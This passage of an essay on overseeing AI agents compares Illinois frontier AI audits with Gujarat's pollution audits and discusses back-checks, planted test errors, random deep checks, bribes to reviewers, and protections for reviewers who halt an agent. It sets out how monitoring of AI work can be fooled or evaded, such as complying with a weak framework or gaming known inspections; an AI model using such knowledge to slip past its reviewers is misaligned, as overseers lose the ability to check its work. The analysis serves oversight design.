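Illinois will rely on an arrangement like Gujarat's old one, in which a company hires its own qualified auditor and the law forbids certain conflicts of interest. But AI developers with $500 million in revenue can afford proper audits, and their auditors must publish a summary of their findings, which puts the auditors' reputations at risk. Gujarat's experience is a reason to worry about this system, but it does not show that auditors in Illinois will lie.

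Gujarat's reforms would be harder to copy for AI oversight. A second engineer can put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Suppose Ruth becomes an auditor, a regulator randomly assigns her funds whose contracts she must review, and a central pool pays her well for the work. She will honestly report that the dangerous guarantee looks fine. A second auditor with the same training will agree with her, and she will earn the full accuracy bonus.

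In some parts of an AI audit, the auditor can establish plain facts, such as whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised, whether its monitors were switched on, and whether anyone looked at the alarms. Assigning auditors independently and back-checking their work should make them more honest about these facts. The Illinois audit mainly covers whether a developer complies with the law, which includes having and following its own safety framework, so much of it may consist of such checks. But a developer could receive an excellent report for perfectly following a weak framework.

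Factories knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their cleaning equipment only on those days. An AI agent's work is easier to recheck because its log stays the same however many people read it. A regulator could give the same month of contracts to two reviewers who don't know about each other, and ask a specialist to settle any disagreement.

Random assignment needs a supply of competent reviewers. More than thirty audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, but far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and a developer may have legitimate concerns about sharing its secrets with any of them. Embedded evaluators would learn more about one company than a visiting auditor could, but they might also become too close to it. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial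 once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### Planted errors and random deep checks

Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because violations were common. An auditor who reported, without measuring, that every reading met the limit would have been wrong about 44 per cent of the time. With back-checks on 20 per cent of readings, each such report had about a 9 per cent chance of being contradicted by one. An AI agent may make mistakes far less often. If so, back-checks would less often expose a reviewer who approved its work without checking, and a careful reviewer would have to check more work to find each mistake.

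Suppose a reviewer saves $1 worth of effort by approving a contract unread, and an inspector re-examines 20 per cent of approvals.

| What the inspector looks for | Chance of exposing an unread approval | Penalty needed to outweigh the $1 saved |
|---|---|---|
| A missed error, when 44% of contracts contain one | 8.8% | about $11 |
| A missed error, when 1% of contracts contain one | 0.2% | $500 |
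| Evidence that the reviewer did no work | 20% | $5 |

The last row is based on the optimistic assumption that the inspector can always tell whether a reviewer has done the review. A record of which pages a reviewer opened would have exposed the practice that Cigna's former employees describe, but a reviewer can also open a page without reading it.

Planted errors provide a better test because the inspector already knows the right answer. Martin had nobody above him to plant any, but a mandate can give a regulator that role. The regulator could slip invented contracts containing errors into the reviewer's files and mark them in its own records so that they never take effect. A reviewer who catches 86 per cent of such errors would miss three in a row less than three times in a thousand, so three misses in a row would be strong evidence that someone was not reading carefully or could not understand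 the contracts. Paying some reviewers for each planted error they find would help to show which of these was the cause.

In a 2012 theoretical paper cited by Duflo and colleagues, the economist David Rahman proposed a related scheme in which a principal secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. Duflo and colleagues considered back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. A reliable AI agent makes few errors, so planting them may be the only way to get enough to test a reviewer. But a regulator can only plant kinds of error that it already knows about, so a reviewer who finds every false invoice could still miss a new kind of guarantee.

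Random deep checks can find problems that nobody knew to plant. A specialist like Martin spends a full day on a few contracts Ruth has approved, instead of repeating her review. If he examines 5 per cent of them, he has only a one in twenty chance of picking a particular fund's dangerous guarantee, so he will probably not save that fund. But if 100 funds have signed similar guarantees, he is almost certain to find at least one. The regulator can then warn the other funds and plant guarantees of this kind in future tests. A few experts can improve the work of many ordinary reviewers in this way, if the regulator passes on what they learn.

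### Paying for errors and protecting the people who find them

A regulator could also pay reviewers for each real error they find. This would give them the opposite incentive to a scorecard that rewards speed. If an agent rarely makes mistakes, reviewers may have to earn most of this pay by finding planted errors.

Reviewers might also report everything that looks slightly odd. If a correct report earns $500 and a false alarm costs nothing, they gain by flagging every contract. If they were charged $10 for each false alarm, they would gain only by flagging contracts with at least about a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the charge is too high, reviewers will keep quiet about serious dangers they are unsure of.

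A principal may also offer a reviewer more for silence than the reward for reporting. If a reviewer would receive $10,000 for reporting the late payments, Martin could offer $20,000 to overlook them and still keep $40,000 of the year's profit. Random assignment makes such a deal harder to arrange, and back-checks make it riskier. A reviewer would demand a much larger bribe if they could lose years of well-paid work when a second reviewer found the delays.

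Finding an error doesn't help if the reviewer cannot safely act on it. Polish clerks had the formal power to change a category but feared their supervisors. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary authority, but it does not itself protect them if their employer dislikes how they use it. Illinois goes further on reporting by requiring large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates and give directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But employees who can report a dangerous system may still have no power to stop it.

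An organisation could let a reviewer stop an agent without a manager's permission, and require someone else to sign a written reason before the agent restarts. It could take decisions about the reviewer's pay and promotion away from managers who depend on the agent. It could also ask reviewers to justify a random sample of their approvals as well as their objections, so that they could no longer count on avoiding paperwork by approving. That incentive was part of the problem in the Polish job centres, and Sterz and colleagues identified it as a danger of accountability.

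Protected reviewers may stop an agent too often. Suppose a day's halt costs a fund $5,000, and the reviewer sees a 1 per cent chance that a contract will lose $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so the fund would do better to continue. A reviewer who takes the blame for losses but not for delays would stop the agent anyway. The organisation can discourage this by also reviewing needless halts, as long as it judges them by what the reviewer knew at the time and not by whether the danger turned out to be real.

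This kind of authority would have helped a Polish clerk who knew that a category was wrong, but it would do much less for Ruth, who could not tell which contract to stop.
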